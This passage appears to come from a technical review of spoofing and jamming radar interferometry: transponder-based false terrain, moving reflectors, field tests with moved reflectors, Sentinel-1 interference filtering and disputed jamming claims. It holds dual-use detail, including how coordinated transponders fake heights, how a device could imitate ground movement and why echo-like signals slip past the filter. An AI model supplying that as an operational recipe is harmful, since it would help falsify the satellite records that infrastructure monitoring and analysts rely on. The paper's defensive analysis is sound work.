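The ground disappears along with the false signal where the two phases agree, and the ground's amplitude doubles where they are half a cycle apart. Since δ varies across the terrain, the cleaned image has light and dark bands, which appeared in the simulations with both noise and false targets. Tang and Wang calculate that half of the treated area keeps at least its original signal-to-noise ratio and two thirds loses no more than 3 dB. They suggest treating only the part of the image that the false signal covers.

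The method has a further drawback for interferometry, because it turns two images into one and leaves no pair from which to calculate height. A two-antenna radar can therefore recover a picture of the affected ground, but not its elevation.

### Two transmitters working together

Tang, Guo and Wang replied a year later in *The 3D Active Deception Jamming of SAR* (2007), arguing that deceiving an interferometric radar takes at least two transmitters, whereas falsifying an ordinary SAR image takes only one. They preferred to blot out the border between false and real terrain. This would hide a sudden step in height, but the strip would probably have low coherence, and a closed ring of low coherence around a smooth area would itself be suspicious.

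Two transmitters can produce a chosen height because each pixel then contains the sum of two false signals. Each signal has a fixed phase difference between the antennas, but the transmitters stand in different places, so their signals combine differently at antenna 1 and antenna 2. An attacker can in principle give the combined signal any phase difference by changing the balance between the two signals for each false point. If both transmitters have the same difference in distance to the two antennas, they behave like one.

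*Research of 3-D Deceptive Interfering Method for Single-Pass Spaceborne InSAR* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) compared the use of one transmitter with the use of two in a simulation based on TanDEM-X. The terrain was a square 4,096 metres across, and the false signal was as strong as the real echo. With one transmitter, the planned phase cancelled out and the false area stood out in the interferogram. Unwrapping errors also changed the computed elevation of the real ground around it. With two transmitters, the false phase in the interferogram followed the plan, and the elevation model contained the intended false heights.

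The amplitude image looked the same in both cases, so an analyst who inspected only its brightness could not have told them apart. Wu and colleagues use maps to show the agreement between planned and recovered terrain, but do not give an error in metres.

Huang, Dong and Zhao (2014), in *Investigation on Countermeasure against SAR Dual-channel Cancellation Technique with Multi-jammers*, found in theory and simulation that coordinated transmitters also weaken cancellation in two-channel radars. A single phase shift can match one transmitter's signal across the two images, but leaves some signal from any transmitter with a different path difference.

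Feng and colleagues tested their detector only against one fixed transmitter, although the simulation with two transmitters had been published three years earlier and Xu, Wu and Liu worked on both papers. The detector's success rate of 96.84% does not apply to coordinated transmitters. Their false phase can vary with range, as real terrain does, so a search for a constant would probably miss it.

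Wu and colleagues found that even when the two false scenes are coordinated, a false point lands at a slightly different range in the second image than the real ground it is meant to cover. The offset is zero at the transmitter's position. In simulations with baselines of 200, 500 and 800 metres, it grew with both the baseline and the distance between the transmitter and the false point. Once it exceeds a pixel, the two false scenes no longer line up and the interferogram shows noise. The offset therefore limits how far a believable false scene can extend from the transmitter, and a defender can measure it.

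### Moving reflectors

Moving the source is another way to avoid a constant phase. In *Passive interfering method for InSAR based on circularly moving strong scatterers* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015), the source is a corner reflector that travels in a circle while the radar passes overhead.

SAR focusing assumes that the ground stays still during the pass, but a circling reflector's distance from the radar rises and falls many times while the radar collects echoes. The software therefore spreads the reflector's echo into a long row of ghost points along the flight direction. These points have slightly different positions and different phases in the two images, so they do not cancel.

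The simulation placed one such reflector in flat terrain measuring 1,424 by 892 metres. Coherence, which was above 0.9 without the reflector, fell sharply along the row of ghosts. Unwrapping failed on one side of the scene, which produced serious height errors well away from the reflector. The study's calculation directly from the ghosts' phase gives a height error of less than half a metre, so most of the damage came from lost coherence and wrong phase cycles.

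An attacker cannot use the method to produce a chosen height, so it is jamming rather than spoofing. It also has practical limits. The simulated echo was 35 dB stronger than the background, a factor of about 3,000 in power. One reflector affected a strip more than two kilometres long but only about two metres wide, so covering an area would take many reflectors. The long row of evenly spaced bright points is also easy to see in the amplitude image, even for an analyst who does not know what caused it.

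In *A New Three-Dimension Deceptive Scene Generation against Single-Pass Multibaseline InSAR*, Ji, Dai and colleagues (2020) describe earlier work in which a moving transponder removed the constant phase but produced only noise-like interference. They add that the surroundings often restrict the transponder's movement.

### More antennas and more transponders

A radar with three antennas gives a defender a second, independent phase difference. An attacker can balance two transponders to produce the planned phase difference between antennas 1 and 2, but once that balance is set, the geometry determines the phase at antenna 3. Ji and colleagues generalise this into the rule that an attacker needs at least as many transponders as the radar has antennas to control the false height fully.

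The rule was tested on a simulated airborne radar with three antennas. The aircraft flew at 8,000 metres, with baselines of 2 and 5 metres from the first antenna to the other two. The real scene was a flat square 200 metres across. The false signal represented hilly terrain up to 35 metres high and was 5 dB stronger than the background, or about three times its power. The same attack was run with three transponders and with two.

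| Place on the false terrain | Planned height | Recovered with three transponders | Recovered with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check point, at the summit | 35 m | 34.40 m | 10.31 m |
| Second check point | 6.94 m | 7.41 m | 10.11 m |
| Third check point | 14.67 m | 14.01 m | 6.40 m |
| Highest point anywhere | 35 m | 34.63 m | 65.46 m |

In a separate test with five isolated points between 20 and 40 metres high, three transponders reproduced every height to within 0.7 metres. Two transponders gave some points negative heights, which also put those points in the wrong place on the map because the software uses height to convert range into ground position.

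A spoofing attack that fails to produce the planned terrain can still produce false terrain. With two transponders, the elevation model still showed a 65-metre peak on flat ground. Comparing baselines could give an analyst reason to doubt the peak, because antennas 1 and 2 would still give the planned height while antennas 1 and 3 would give a different one. Ji and colleagues did not test this comparison as a detector, but the disagreement follows from their equations.

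The simulated case was also fairly easy to unwrap. In this geometry, one phase cycle corresponds to about 120 metres of height on the short baseline and 48 metres on the long one, so the false hill fits within a single cycle. With the 200-metre satellite baseline that Feng and colleagues simulated, a cycle corresponds to only about 30 metres. A 35-metre hill would then cross a cycle boundary, and its slopes would have to be smooth enough for the software to unwrap.

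The number of antennas limits cancellation in the same way. Cancelling each transponder uses up one of the radar's images. A radar with three antennas can cancel one transponder and keep two cleaned images, enough in principle to measure height, or cancel two transponders and keep one image. Cancelling three transponders with different path differences would leave no images. This count comes from the algebra and assumes that the radar knows each transponder's phase differences exactly. It suggests that adding antennas makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, since an attacker can add another transponder for each new antenna.

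### A defence with several baselines

Lang, Tang and colleagues (2022) use several baselines to detect and suppress false targets at sea. Their software picks out bright targets from the sea background, then compares each target's position across the images. A false target shifts between images differently from a real one. This difference resembles the range offset that Wu and colleagues treated as a limit on the attacker.

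The software then uses the interferometric phase and some prior knowledge to sort false targets from true ones. It locates the transmitter by combining the phases from several baselines with the known geometry of the radar. It can then weight the antenna signals so that those arriving from the transmitter's direction cancel, a technique called adaptive beamforming. In simulation, this suppressed the false targets significantly better than phase cancellation did.

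The sea is a favourable setting because ships are bright, their background is mostly dark, and the surface is nearly level, which makes prior knowledge of the true phase easy to obtain. A city, by contrast, has thousands of bright targets at many heights. The method addresses two-dimensional deception, in which false targets are made to look right in an ordinary radar image, but not the coordinated false terrain of Ji and colleagues. If there are as many transponders as antennas, beamforming has the same limit as cancellation. A short search found no later defence designed specifically for InSAR.

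Another approach, from work on ordinary SAR, is to make the radar's pulses harder to copy. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) varies the starting phase of the transmitted pulses and adjusts the focusing filter to match. A transponder that replays an older pulse would then return the wrong phase, and its signal would focus poorly, but one that returns each pulse as it arrives would still copy the phase correctly. According to the paper, some earlier waveform methods lose signal energy or reduce image quality in the range direction. The method requires control of the radar, so it cannot help people who only analyse images from somebody else's satellite.

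### What the simulations assume

The attack papers assume the attacker knows the radar's signal and path. Wu and colleagues predict the satellite's orbit with standard software, while Ji and colleagues say that modern electronic reconnaissance can estimate the necessary radar parameters accurately. The assumption is plausible for civilian satellites, because their operators publish frequencies and orbits. It is less plausible for a military radar that changes its signal or an aircraft that flies an unpredictable course.

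Coordination is the more demanding assumption. Both antennas receive the same transmissions, so a phase error cancels if all the transponders share it, but not if only one has it. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a one-millimetre change in a signal's path shifts its phase by 12 degrees. For some false points in the simulation by Ji and colleagues, the individual signals largely cancel and are several times stronger than their sum, so a small error in one signal becomes a much larger error in the sum.

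Ji and colleagues treat the transponders as identical and argue that a wired connection could keep them synchronised. They do not show how the false terrain changes when timing or signal strength drifts. Testing this would be a better check on whether the spoofing is plausible than another example with perfect transponders. Until someone does, the errors of less than a metre are best read as the accuracy that the geometry permits, which real equipment may not achieve.

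The defence results also depend on idealised conditions. Tang and Wang used real data for the ground but simulated the transmitter, and Feng and colleagues simulated both. Neither paper reports how often its test would give false alarms on a large archive of ordinary images that include layover in cities, bright industrial sites and accidental interference. Layover occurs where the radar receives echoes from the top and bottom of a tall structure at once, and the resulting phase may look irregular without any deception.

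### From height to movement

Short searches in English and Chinese found no study that simulates deceiving repeat-pass measurements of ground movement. Wu and colleagues name false terrain in dual-pass interferometry as a topic for future research, but that topic concerns height rather than ground movement.

The study of moving reflectors by Wu and colleagues comes closest to repeat-pass work, because its signal model has each antenna transmit and receive for itself. But the equations give the reflector the same starting angle in both images. On separate dates, the reflector would normally be at a different point on its circle, which would add phase differences between the ghosts. The simulation also leaves out changes in the ground and the atmosphere between passes. The loss of coherence it found would probably also occur in repeat-pass work, since these additional differences would make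 the images agree even less.

The constant-phase rule does not carry over in the same form. In repeat-pass interferometry the transponder sends a separate signal on each date, and the phase ψ that it adds need not be the same both times. The false phase difference becomes

Δφ(false) = (4π/λ) × (R₁(J) − R₂(J)) + (ψ₁ − ψ₂)

where 1 and 2 now refer to the two dates. The last term is zero in a single-pass system because both antennas receive the same transmission. In a repeat-pass system it survives, so even one device could in principle produce a chosen phase difference. The rule that transponders must match antennas in number therefore offers no protection to repeat-pass monitoring.

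The same term makes the task harder in another way, because any unintended drift in the device also remains in the signal and appears as movement. To imitate slow subsidence, the device would have to control its phase on every pass the analyst uses.

An attacker would also have to deal with the images that already exist. If a false signal begins to dominate a pixel halfway through a record, the earlier images still contain the ground's own phase. Interferograms that link the two periods therefore lose coherence at that pixel, as they would if someone had rebuilt the site. The attacker could avoid this loss only by having the device in place from the start of the record, or by adding a signal too weak to replace the ground's echo. The weaker signal would also limit the false movement the attacker could produce.

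## Field experiments with reflectors and transponders

To check how accurately InSAR measures movement, geodesists place reflectors or transponders on the ground, move them by a known amount and compare the satellite measurement with a ground survey. These experiments produce something close to false ground movement, and they are the best physical evidence that a device can set the displacement an InSAR map shows at a point.

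### A transponder moved by 7 mm

Patel (2020) analyses a test in a grass field at Wassenaar, near The Hague, in *Performance analysis of conventional and next-generation artificial geodetic radar reflectors*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The field is flat and has no natural objects with a strong, stable echo, so artificial devices stand out. A Delft team set up two transponders on concrete pads and two corner reflectors nearby, one for the satellites' northbound passes and one for the southbound. On 7 March 2017, the team moved one transponder vertically by 7 mm, accurate to 0.05 mm.

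Patel compared the phase of this transponder with that of the other devices before and after the move. This is called a double difference because it subtracts phases between devices and between dates. The devices were so close together that atmospheric effects largely cancelled. Patel converted the line-of-sight change to vertical movement by assuming that the transponder had not moved sideways.

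Four Sentinel-1 tracks gave eight estimates, ranging from 6.31 to 7.95 mm. Seven were within 0.7 mm of the true value, and the eighth, from a record with a strong drift, was 0.95 mm too large. The closest estimate was 0.01 mm off, but the standard errors were between 0.39 and 0.91 mm, so that match is partly luck.

Ground surveys found the height of the concrete pad stable to within survey error. InSAR had therefore measured a 7 mm movement where the ground had hardly moved. Patel's calculation used the known date of the move, so it shows how accurately InSAR measures an expected jump, but not whether an analyst would notice an unannounced one.

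An earlier blind test, which Patel summarises, gave less consistent results. Researchers in Campomorone, Italy, tilted a transponder on a pipeline and later returned it to horizontal. They expected a line-of-sight movement of 13 to 16 mm. InSAR gave 13.6 mm for the tilt but only 9.8 mm for the return, and a second satellite gave 9.5 mm.

### Repeated and gradual movements

In *Corner Reflector Network Graz*, Gutjahr and Avian report three years of observations from four reflectors around Graz, Austria. Two are at the airport, and one of these stands on a mechanism that shifts it east or west and up or down. They simulated several movements, measured most of them independently with a laser scanner, and used the other airport reflector as a stable reference. They compared InSAR with the ground survey about 90 times.

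| Orbit | Mean difference from ground survey | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Northbound, orbit 146 | 0.75 mm | 1.07 mm |
| Southbound, orbit 22 | −0.46 mm | 1.31 mm |
| Southbound, orbit 124 | 0.06 mm | 1.96 mm |

The averages are close to the survey, but the spread means that a single measurement could easily be 2 mm off.

The Graz reflectors have two heads, so satellites can observe them from both sides. Physically moving one therefore produces both sequences that a believable false movement needs, and the small mean differences in all three orbits suggest that the two sequences would agree. However, Gutjahr and Avian were testing accuracy and did not try to mislead anyone.

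An experiment in the Czech city of Ostrava came closer to the usual slow pace of subsidence. Struhár, Kačmařík and colleagues (2021), in *Testing polygon for simulated vertical displacement measurements*, put a corner reflector on the roof of a 35-metre university building. They raised it by 2.5 mm once a month during 2020, a total of 30 mm, to simulate the movement of infrastructure. Their software automatically downloaded and processed the Sentinel-1 images, and estimated a rise of 27.6 mm a year from one track and 29.9 mm from the other.

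The errors in individual height measurements had a standard deviation of 2.1 mm on one track and 2.5 mm on the other, about the size of a monthly step. The steps were far too small to cause errors in phase unwrapping. A satellite navigation receiver on the same frame rose with the reflector and measured 27.7 mm a year. Both instruments on the roof therefore indicated a rise of about 3 cm, although the building had not risen by that amount.

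### Device motion and ground motion

These results follow from what the satellite measures, which is the length of the radar path to whatever returns the strongest echo in the pixel. For an artificial point, the apparent displacement is the sum of several parts:

d(apparent) = d(ground) + d(mount) + d(electronics) − d(reference) + noise

Here d(ground) is the movement of the soil or building, d(mount) is the movement of the device relative to that soil or building, d(electronics) is any change in the delay inside a transponder, and d(reference) is the movement of the reference point. A passive reflector has no electronics, so d(electronics) is zero. The phase measures only the sum of these terms. A geodesist who installs a reflector tries to keep every term except d(ground) close to zero, while a spoofer would control one of those other terms.

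The mount can produce a large false movement by accident. In *First experiences with active C-band radar reflectors and Sentinel-1*, Gisinger, Eineder and colleagues tested devices at the German Aerospace Center near Munich. One passive reflector drifted 9.2 mm a year relative to another, presumably because both stood loosely on grassland. The concrete pads at Wassenaar tilted by up to about 2 mm, which Patel attributes to the soil swelling and shrinking.

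The Wassenaar transponder also showed that electronics can produce false signs of movement. Between 12 and 15 June 2017, three months after the deliberate move, its apparent height changed by an average of 1.44 mm and its brightness jumped. Nobody had touched the site, and ground surveys found no matching movement. The device also drifted by as much as 2.4 mm in 90 days on one track. Once Patel removed the June height change and the drift from the data, the InSAR measurements matched the surveys.

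Patel suspects a malfunction but could not rule out temperature, because the experiment ran from winter into summer and either would cause a gradual change. A newer transponder in the same field behaved much like a corner reflector. The change is relevant to spoofing because it looked like movement while the device stood still. None of the teams deliberately altered a transponder's phase to imitate movement, so the evidence for electronic control is weaker than the evidence for physically moving a device.

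A device can affect measurements at other pixels if analysts choose it as the reference. In *A Low-Cost C-band Active Reflector for InSAR deformation monitoring*, Luzi, Espín-López and colleagues monitored a forested slope in Andorra that had partly collapsed. They measured passive reflectors on the moving slope against a transponder on stable ground nearby. When the transponder's phase became less steady towards the end of the record, the passive reflectors' results did too.

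### How stable transponders are

A transponder that imitates slow movement must not drift by more than the movement it is meant to show. Another Delft team tested three commercial transponders at Wassenaar over four months. *First analysis of C-band ECR transponders for InSAR geodesy* (van der Marel, van Leijen and Hanssen, 2018) reports that the double differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 mm along the line of sight. This includes errors from both the transponder and the corner reflector it is compared with, which would be about 0.57 mm each if they contributed equally. It also includes small movements of the platforms, so the team considers 0.5 mm a reasonable estimate for one transponder.

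Each device has a footprint of about 67 by 36 cm, yet its average echo is as strong as that of a triangular corner reflector with edges 1.03 metres long. An object this small can therefore dominate a pixel several metres across, at least where the background is fairly dark.

A research centre near Barcelona developed a cheaper transponder, which it calls an active reflector. In *Deformation monitoring using SAR interferometry and active and passive reflectors*, Crosetto, Luzi and colleagues tested it on their campus from October 2019 to January 2020. Its apparent displacement varied between −4.3 and +2.6 mm, with a standard deviation of 1.55 mm. They consider this a pessimistic estimate of the device's stability because it also includes atmospheric effects and any movement of the reference. A passive reflector beside it drifted by about 6 mm, probably because it was settling.

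| Test | Length of record | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar, van der Marel and colleagues | 4 months | 0.8 mm |
| Near Munich, Gisinger and colleagues | 90 days | 1.2 mm, after removal of a steady trend |
| Near Barcelona, Crosetto and colleagues | 3 months | 1.55 mm |
| Andorra, Luzi and colleagues | More than 3 years | 1.86 mm |

The tests used different devices, references and processing, so the table cannot be used to rank the products, but errors of one or two millimetres appear to be normal. Random errors of that size would not hide a sustained false trend of 1 cm a year. With 60 images spread evenly over a year and independent errors of 1.5 mm, the standard error of a fitted trend is about 0.7 mm a year.

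Temperature is a bigger problem because it causes errors that are not independent. *Active reflectors for interferometric SAR deformation measurement* (Wassie, Crosetto and colleagues, 2021) reports a strong correlation between temperature and the phase of the Barcelona device, and derives a calibration curve to correct for the effect. In Andorra, the same group's device varied by about 5 mm in either direction, with a yearly pattern. *Experimental Study of the Stability of a Low-Cost C-Band Active Reflector* (Luzi, Gao and Espin-Lopez, 2025) is a later study devoted to this problem.

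Commercial transponders are less sensitive to temperature but still affected by it. Czikhardt, van der Marel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Compact Radar Transponders for InSAR Geodesy*, measured a shift of 0.07 to 0.15 mm per degree Celsius. A seasonal range of 25 degrees would then produce about 2 to 4 mm of apparent movement. Over several years this cycle would largely average out of a fitted trend, but in a record that runs only from winter to summer it could look like steady movement. A spoofer would have to correct for temperature or accept an extra seasonal signal.

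### How the tests differ from an attack

To make their devices easy to find and measure, the researchers surveyed the positions, aimed the reflectors at the satellites and chose sites with a weak background where they could. At Wassenaar, van der Marel and colleagues used software to find the brightest pixel around each known position. An analyst mapping a whole region has no such list of devices and may discard an artificial point during routine quality checks.

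Gisinger and colleagues note that operating active radar devices in Europe requires a licence, and they obtained a temporary one from the German regulator. A licensing register could help an analyst explain a suspicious point, but it would not list an unlicensed transponder and probably would not list a passive reflector.

Each device controlled the measurement at one point. No team tried to create a smooth pattern over a wide area or to coordinate transponders as in the simulations of false terrain. In a town, a single false point could be checked against measurements from neighbouring buildings, but on a forested slope like the one in Andorra, artificial reflectors may be the only usable points, so there would be fewer measurements to check it against. None of the teams tested whether a device could deceive a learned system or an analyst who did not know about the device.

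### Signs of an artificial point

A newly installed device should make its pixel brighter from one image to the next. When Struhár and colleagues installed their three reflectors, the echoes rose by about 8, 12 and 14 dB, which is a 6- to 25-fold increase in power. Software could search an archive for such jumps. None of these experiments measured how often that search would find a hidden device or mistakenly flag a new roof or a parked lorry.

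An experiment in Slovenia suggests that transponders are difficult to find in built-up surroundings. Crosetto and colleagues installed one in the Vipava valley, near several other bright objects, and could not identify it clearly in single images. They had to search 28 images for pixels that brightened just after the installation date. This left three candidates, one of which they judged to be the transponder. A defender would usually know neither the date nor the approximate place, and a device present since the start of the archive would produce no jump in brightness.

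Loss of power could also reveal a transponder. The Andorra transponder stopped working twice, once because of a cable fault and once because its battery ran down, and both times its pixel became only as bright as the surrounding ground. An ordinary building would not normally disappear from a few images and return. After the team fitted a larger battery, however, the device ran continuously from May 2022 until the study ended two years later.

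A transponder's apparent position could also be wrong. Gisinger and colleagues found that their passive reflector appeared within about 3 cm of its surveyed distance from the satellite, but that delays in the electronics made the transponders appear 1.2 to 2.2 metres too far away. Given the geometry of the two viewing directions, an uncorrected transponder would appear about 2 metres below its true height, which on open ground would be beneath the surface. Nobody has tested using this error to detect spoofing, and the method would fail if the spoofer compensated for the delay. The apparent position also may not show where the device is. Patel cites a calibration transponder whose adjustable delay made its bright point appear over a lake.

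A link between phase and temperature would be weaker evidence, because buildings expand as they warm. Concrete and steel lengthen by roughly 0.012 mm per metre for each degree, so the top of a 35-metre building would rise by about 0.4 mm per degree. This is several times the effect that Czikhardt and colleagues found in transponders. Struhár and colleagues saw their building's expansion in the InSAR record. The same pattern would be more suspicious at a point on open ground, although a metal fence or mast might also cause it.

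A simultaneous change in brightness and phase may be more informative. Both changed when the Wassenaar transponder faltered in June 2017, and Patel proposes using brightness to indicate a transponder's electrical condition. But heavy snow in a corner reflector at the same site also weakened the echo and corrupted the phase, so any alarm would have to be checked against weather records.

Struhár and colleagues suggest using the Ostrava reflector to simulate unusual movements and to develop software that detects them. A spoofing test could also check whether the software can distinguish a reflector that someone has raised from a building that has moved.

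## Interference recorded by working satellites

Radar satellites share their frequencies with many transmitters on the ground, so their archives contain many accidental examples of how stray signals affect an image. Users of Sentinel-1 have reported damaged patches in its images since the mission began in 2014. Recchia and colleagues list military and weather radars among the known sources. The number of sources could grow, because in 2023 European regulators were considering whether to move weather radars from 5.6 GHz to between 5.365 and 5.470 GHz, a range that includes Sentinel-1's own frequency.

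### How Sentinel-1 filters interference

Since 23 March 2022, ESA's software has filtered interference out of the raw data before focusing the image. A thorough search of every image would take too much computing time, so the software starts with a quick check and searches further only if the check finds something.

The check uses a gap at the start of each burst. The radar has begun to transmit, but the first echo takes about five milliseconds to return, and until then the receiver records only background noise. *C-band RFI contamination monitoring and operational mitigation in Sentinel-1 products* (Recchia, Franceschi and colleagues, 2022) expresses this noise as a temperature. The ground's natural microwave emission is roughly 300 kelvin or less, while a monitoring website run by the Italian company Aresys lists major interference events above 2,500 kelvin. A strong transmitter active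 during the gap is therefore easy to detect.

If the check finds interference, the software looks for raw samples that are improbably strong. An echo from natural ground is the sum of many random reflections, so its amplitude should follow a known curve, the Rayleigh distribution. The software estimates the local spread σ and sets a threshold

T = σ√(−2 ln(1 − F))

where F is the share of clean samples that should fall below it. If F were 0.999, for example, T would be 3.7σ, or about three times the mean amplitude. The software replaces any stronger sample with another sample from the raw data.

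The software also compares the spectrum of the received signal with that of the radar's own pulse. It averages over a block of echoes to detect persistent interference and compares line by line to detect short events. It then sets the affected frequencies to zero and strengthens the rest to make up for the lost power. Recchia and colleagues call the correction destructive because it changes the raw samples. Each product therefore includes a file that records how much of every burst the software found to be affected.

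In *Sentinel-1*, a technical note on these files, Hajduch, Franceschi and colleagues (2022) tested the filter by adding simulated interference to real raw data from two scenes, the Amazon rainforest and a site in the German Alps with calibration transponders. The added signals were 20 to 50 dB stronger than the echoes, or 100 to 100,000 times their power. The coherence between the filtered rainforest image and the original was above 0.95 throughout the area tested. With 30 independent pixels, this corresponds to a phase error of at most about 2.4 degrees, or 0.19 mm, by the formula of Ferretti and colleagues.

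The filter therefore repairs this kind of damage well. But the test signals were all either short pulses or at most 1 MHz wide, and they were strong enough to distinguish easily from echoes. Hajduch and colleagues did not test weak signals that resemble an echo.

### What the contamination figures count

In September 2023, Recchia and colleagues reported that the filter had acted on 17.65% of products from the interferometric wide-swath mode, which covers a strip 250 km wide, and that interference affected 1.17% of bursts. Both figures had already appeared in their May 2022 talk, so they describe the filter's first two months, not 2023.

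The first figure is much larger because a whole product counts as affected if even one of its bursts is. In an example from Hajduch and colleagues, one polarisation of a product contains 33 bursts. If the check flags one of them, only 3% of the bursts are affected, but the product is counted in the 17.65%.

In June 2026, Miranda and colleagues stated that the filter had reduced contamination from 20% to below 1%. They do not specify what these percentages measure. The 20% is close to the earlier share of affected products, so "below 1%" may be the share of products that still contain visible interference.

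| Figure | What it counts | Before or after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 17.65% | Wide-swath products on which the filter acted | Before |
| 1.17% | Bursts in which the noise check found interference | Before |
| 20% | Contamination, in an undefined unit | Before |
| Below 1% | Contamination, in an undefined unit | After |

The 1.17% is the share of bursts that the check flagged before filtering. It leaves out any interference that the check missed, and it does not measure how much interference remains after filtering.

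The percentages also average over large differences between regions and modes. In the extra-wide mode, which covers a 400 km strip at coarser resolution, the filter acted on only 1.74% of products. An InSAR analyst needs to know how often interference reaches a particular place, and cannot learn that from a global average.

Products that ESA processed before March 2022 were not filtered for interference, so a long record of ground movement can mix filtered and unfiltered images. ESA plans to start reprocessing data from the entire mission in the second half of 2027. ESA's *ClearSAR-Track 1*, a contest for learned interference detectors, states that standard Sentinel-1 processing does not mitigate interference. This is true of the older products but contradicts ESA's documents on the filter.

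### What the filter leaves behind

Miranda and colleagues name two kinds of remaining interference: signals the noise check misses, and persistent local interference they label "jamming".

The check can miss a signal because it samples only a few milliseconds per burst. In one file that Hajduch and colleagues reproduce, successive checks of the same strip are about 2.8 seconds apart. A radar with a rotating antenna could sweep its beam across the satellite between two checks, and neither would detect it. Hajduch and colleagues show an image product with visible interference that the check missed.

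ESA has since narrowed this gap. In the first version of the filter, a flagged burst triggered the full search only for that burst. From software version 3.51, one flagged burst triggers the search for every burst in the same polarisation. The newer satellite Sentinel-1C also has dedicated noise pulses for detecting interference.

More checks would not help with a signal that looks like noise. On 3 April 2022, eleven days after ESA switched the filter on, Sentinel-1 recorded transmissions from another satellite, probably a radar satellite using almost the same band. The noise check did not identify them, and Recchia and colleagues report that the full search also failed because the signals were too similar to those of a radar satellite. However, Hajduch and colleagues show a September 2021 image of southern Liberia from which the filter efficiently removed another satellite's interference.

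The April case is the closest match in the Sentinel-1 record to the signal a spoofer would use. A transponder returns a pulse with the expected bandwidth and no conspicuous peak in its spectrum. The pulse's energy is spread over many raw samples until focusing gathers it into a point, so the false echo can be strong in the image but too weak in the raw data to cross the filter's threshold.

Persistent interference is difficult to correct. In an image from 23 October 2021, the filter removed a short signal but left a prolonged one that covered a whole strip. An image from June 2021 contained extremely powerful interference with many peaks, spread over a bandwidth as wide as the radar pulse's. If every frequency contains interference, the software cannot remove it without also removing the echo, and Hajduch and colleagues report that the software could recover only part of such a scene. They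 describe the filter as deliberately conservative, to avoid damaging the rest of the image.

Miranda and colleagues also mapped the interference that remained between 2025 and March 2026, and they mark an increase in a "sensitive area".

### Two images of Dubai

Recchia and colleagues tested how the filter affects interferometry using their pair of Dubai images, from 10 and 22 September 2021, which contain interference in the same place. They made an interferogram and a coherence map without the filter and again with it, and concluded that the filter improves the results where interference is present. They published the maps but no coherence values, so the size of the improvement cannot be compared with that in the LuTan-1 test.

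The Dubai pair also shows why accidental interference seldom imitates ground movement. Even if the same transmitter affected both images, its phase relative to the satellite's echoes did not have to be the same in each. An ordinary radar times its pulses independently of the satellite, so this relative phase differs on each pass and the interference acts as noise.

A filter could also damage clean data by altering its phase. To check this, the team processed an image from 20 October 2021 with and without the filter and measured the coherence between the two versions. Coherence was very high overall, and the versions differed mainly in bursts with interference and in dark areas such as calm water, where weak unwanted tones inside the radar can trigger the filter.

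Recchia and colleagues did not compare the filtered Dubai phase with an independent record of ground movement or with a pair of images from dates without interference, so the cleaner interferogram may still be wrong.

### Claims of jamming at Rostov and Sevastopol

In July 2021, according to Defence Blog (2021), Russian media reported that Sentinel-1 had repeatedly come under electronic attack over the Rostov region, near Ukraine. The evidence came from Twitter users who analyse public satellite data. They described the interference as among the strongest ever recorded, with a unique pattern and a strong effect in both polarisations (the two orientations in which the satellite receives radio waves). One user concluded that Russia had tested "a new toy" near Rostov-on-Don, but found the source hard to pinpoint.

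Other analysts objected that the interference came from a radar, not a jammer. One pointed to similar patterns in images of the Gulf region. Another reasoned that a source visible to Sentinel-1 must work near 5 GHz and was probably some other Russian system. Defence Blog updated its article to include their objections.

None of the observed features shows whether the interference was intentional. A radio wave polarised at 45 degrees reaches both polarisations equally, whatever its purpose. An unfamiliar pattern suggests an unfamiliar transmitter but does not identify its target.

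A similar dispute followed in November 2023 over Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Naval News' *Russia’s Powerful Invisible Defenses Around Sevastopol Rendered Visible* reported the analyst Damien Symon's findings that interference appeared in a Sentinel-1 image from the morning of 23 November and obscured the whole city, including the ships in the harbour, in an image from the next evening. By then, ESA's filter had been in use for 20 months.

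Naval News took this as a sign of a powerful jammer. Ships in the harbour were also reporting positions at an airport about 8 km to the north, which suggested interference with satellite navigation. Satim, a company that analyses radar images, said that satellites on other frequencies, in the X band, did not appear to be affected. Naval News suggested that the transmitter might have been off when they passed, or might have targeted only the C band, which includes Sentinel-1's frequency. It also said that Sentinel-1 might not have been the main target.

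The defence journalist Thomas Withington reached a different conclusion in Armada International's *Deliberate Interference?*. He knew of no Russian ground-based jammer that covers Sentinel-1's frequency, but the S-400 air defence system uses a C-band search radar called the 96L6. He considered this radar the most likely source of the interference, since Russia could be expected to have an S-400 in Crimea. Nuno Miranda and Henri Laur, who managed the mission at ESA, told him that ground radars often contaminate Sentinel-1 data in conflict zones. They said such radars may legitimately use the band and did not regard the interference as deliberate.

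The unaffected X-band satellites fit both explanations, because neither a C-band radar nor a C-band jammer would normally disturb them. The ships' false positions are also weak evidence, since satellite navigation uses frequencies below 1.7 GHz and jamming it would not by itself explain a signal at 5.4 GHz. Withington's explanation requires fewer assumptions, because an air defence radar transmits in normal operation. But he inferred the radar's presence, and nobody identified the transmitter. A log of when the transmitter was active would be better evidence, because a search radar would also transmit when no satellite was overhead, while a jammer aimed at Sentinel-1 would need to transmit only during the satellite's passes.

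Similar interference occurs far from any war. Roper's *Interference on SAR imagery offers tool for OSINT analysis* shows interference from the Swedish navy's coastal surveillance radars, which is visible in most Sentinel-1 images of the area. The radars operate between 5.4 and 5.9 GHz and stand at regular intervals along the coast to monitor air and sea traffic. Given Miranda's reply to Withington, the label "jamming" in his 2026 presentation probably describes how persistent the interference is and does not imply an attack.

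### Finding radars by their stripes

Analysts also get information from this interference. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *An X reveals a Diamond*, the Israeli mapping specialist Harel Dan accidentally changed the noise settings of Sentinel-1 images and saw coloured crosses appear around the world. A ground radar leaves a stripe at right angles to the satellite's path. Northbound and southbound passes produce stripes at different angles, which cross near the transmitter. Dan used the crosses to find Patriot air defence batteries.

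The investigative group Bellingcat turned the idea into a public website, described in the group's *Radar Interference Tracker*. Users can choose a place, see the stripes on a map and view a graph of the dates when interference was strongest. The site's examples include Rostov-on-Don and Crimea.

Weather radars and telecommunications equipment also use the C band, so a stripe does not prove that a military radar is present. Armada International puts a stripe at about 250 by 5 km, an area of 1,250 square kilometres that may contain several possible sources. Bellingcat warns that a site that looks like a military base may not be one, and that the background photographs can be several years old. Mönch, a defence publisher, quotes Dan as saying that the method shows only that a battery or another C-band source is active. Transmitters in other bands can also cause similar stripes, because they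 emit weaker signals at multiples of their main frequency.

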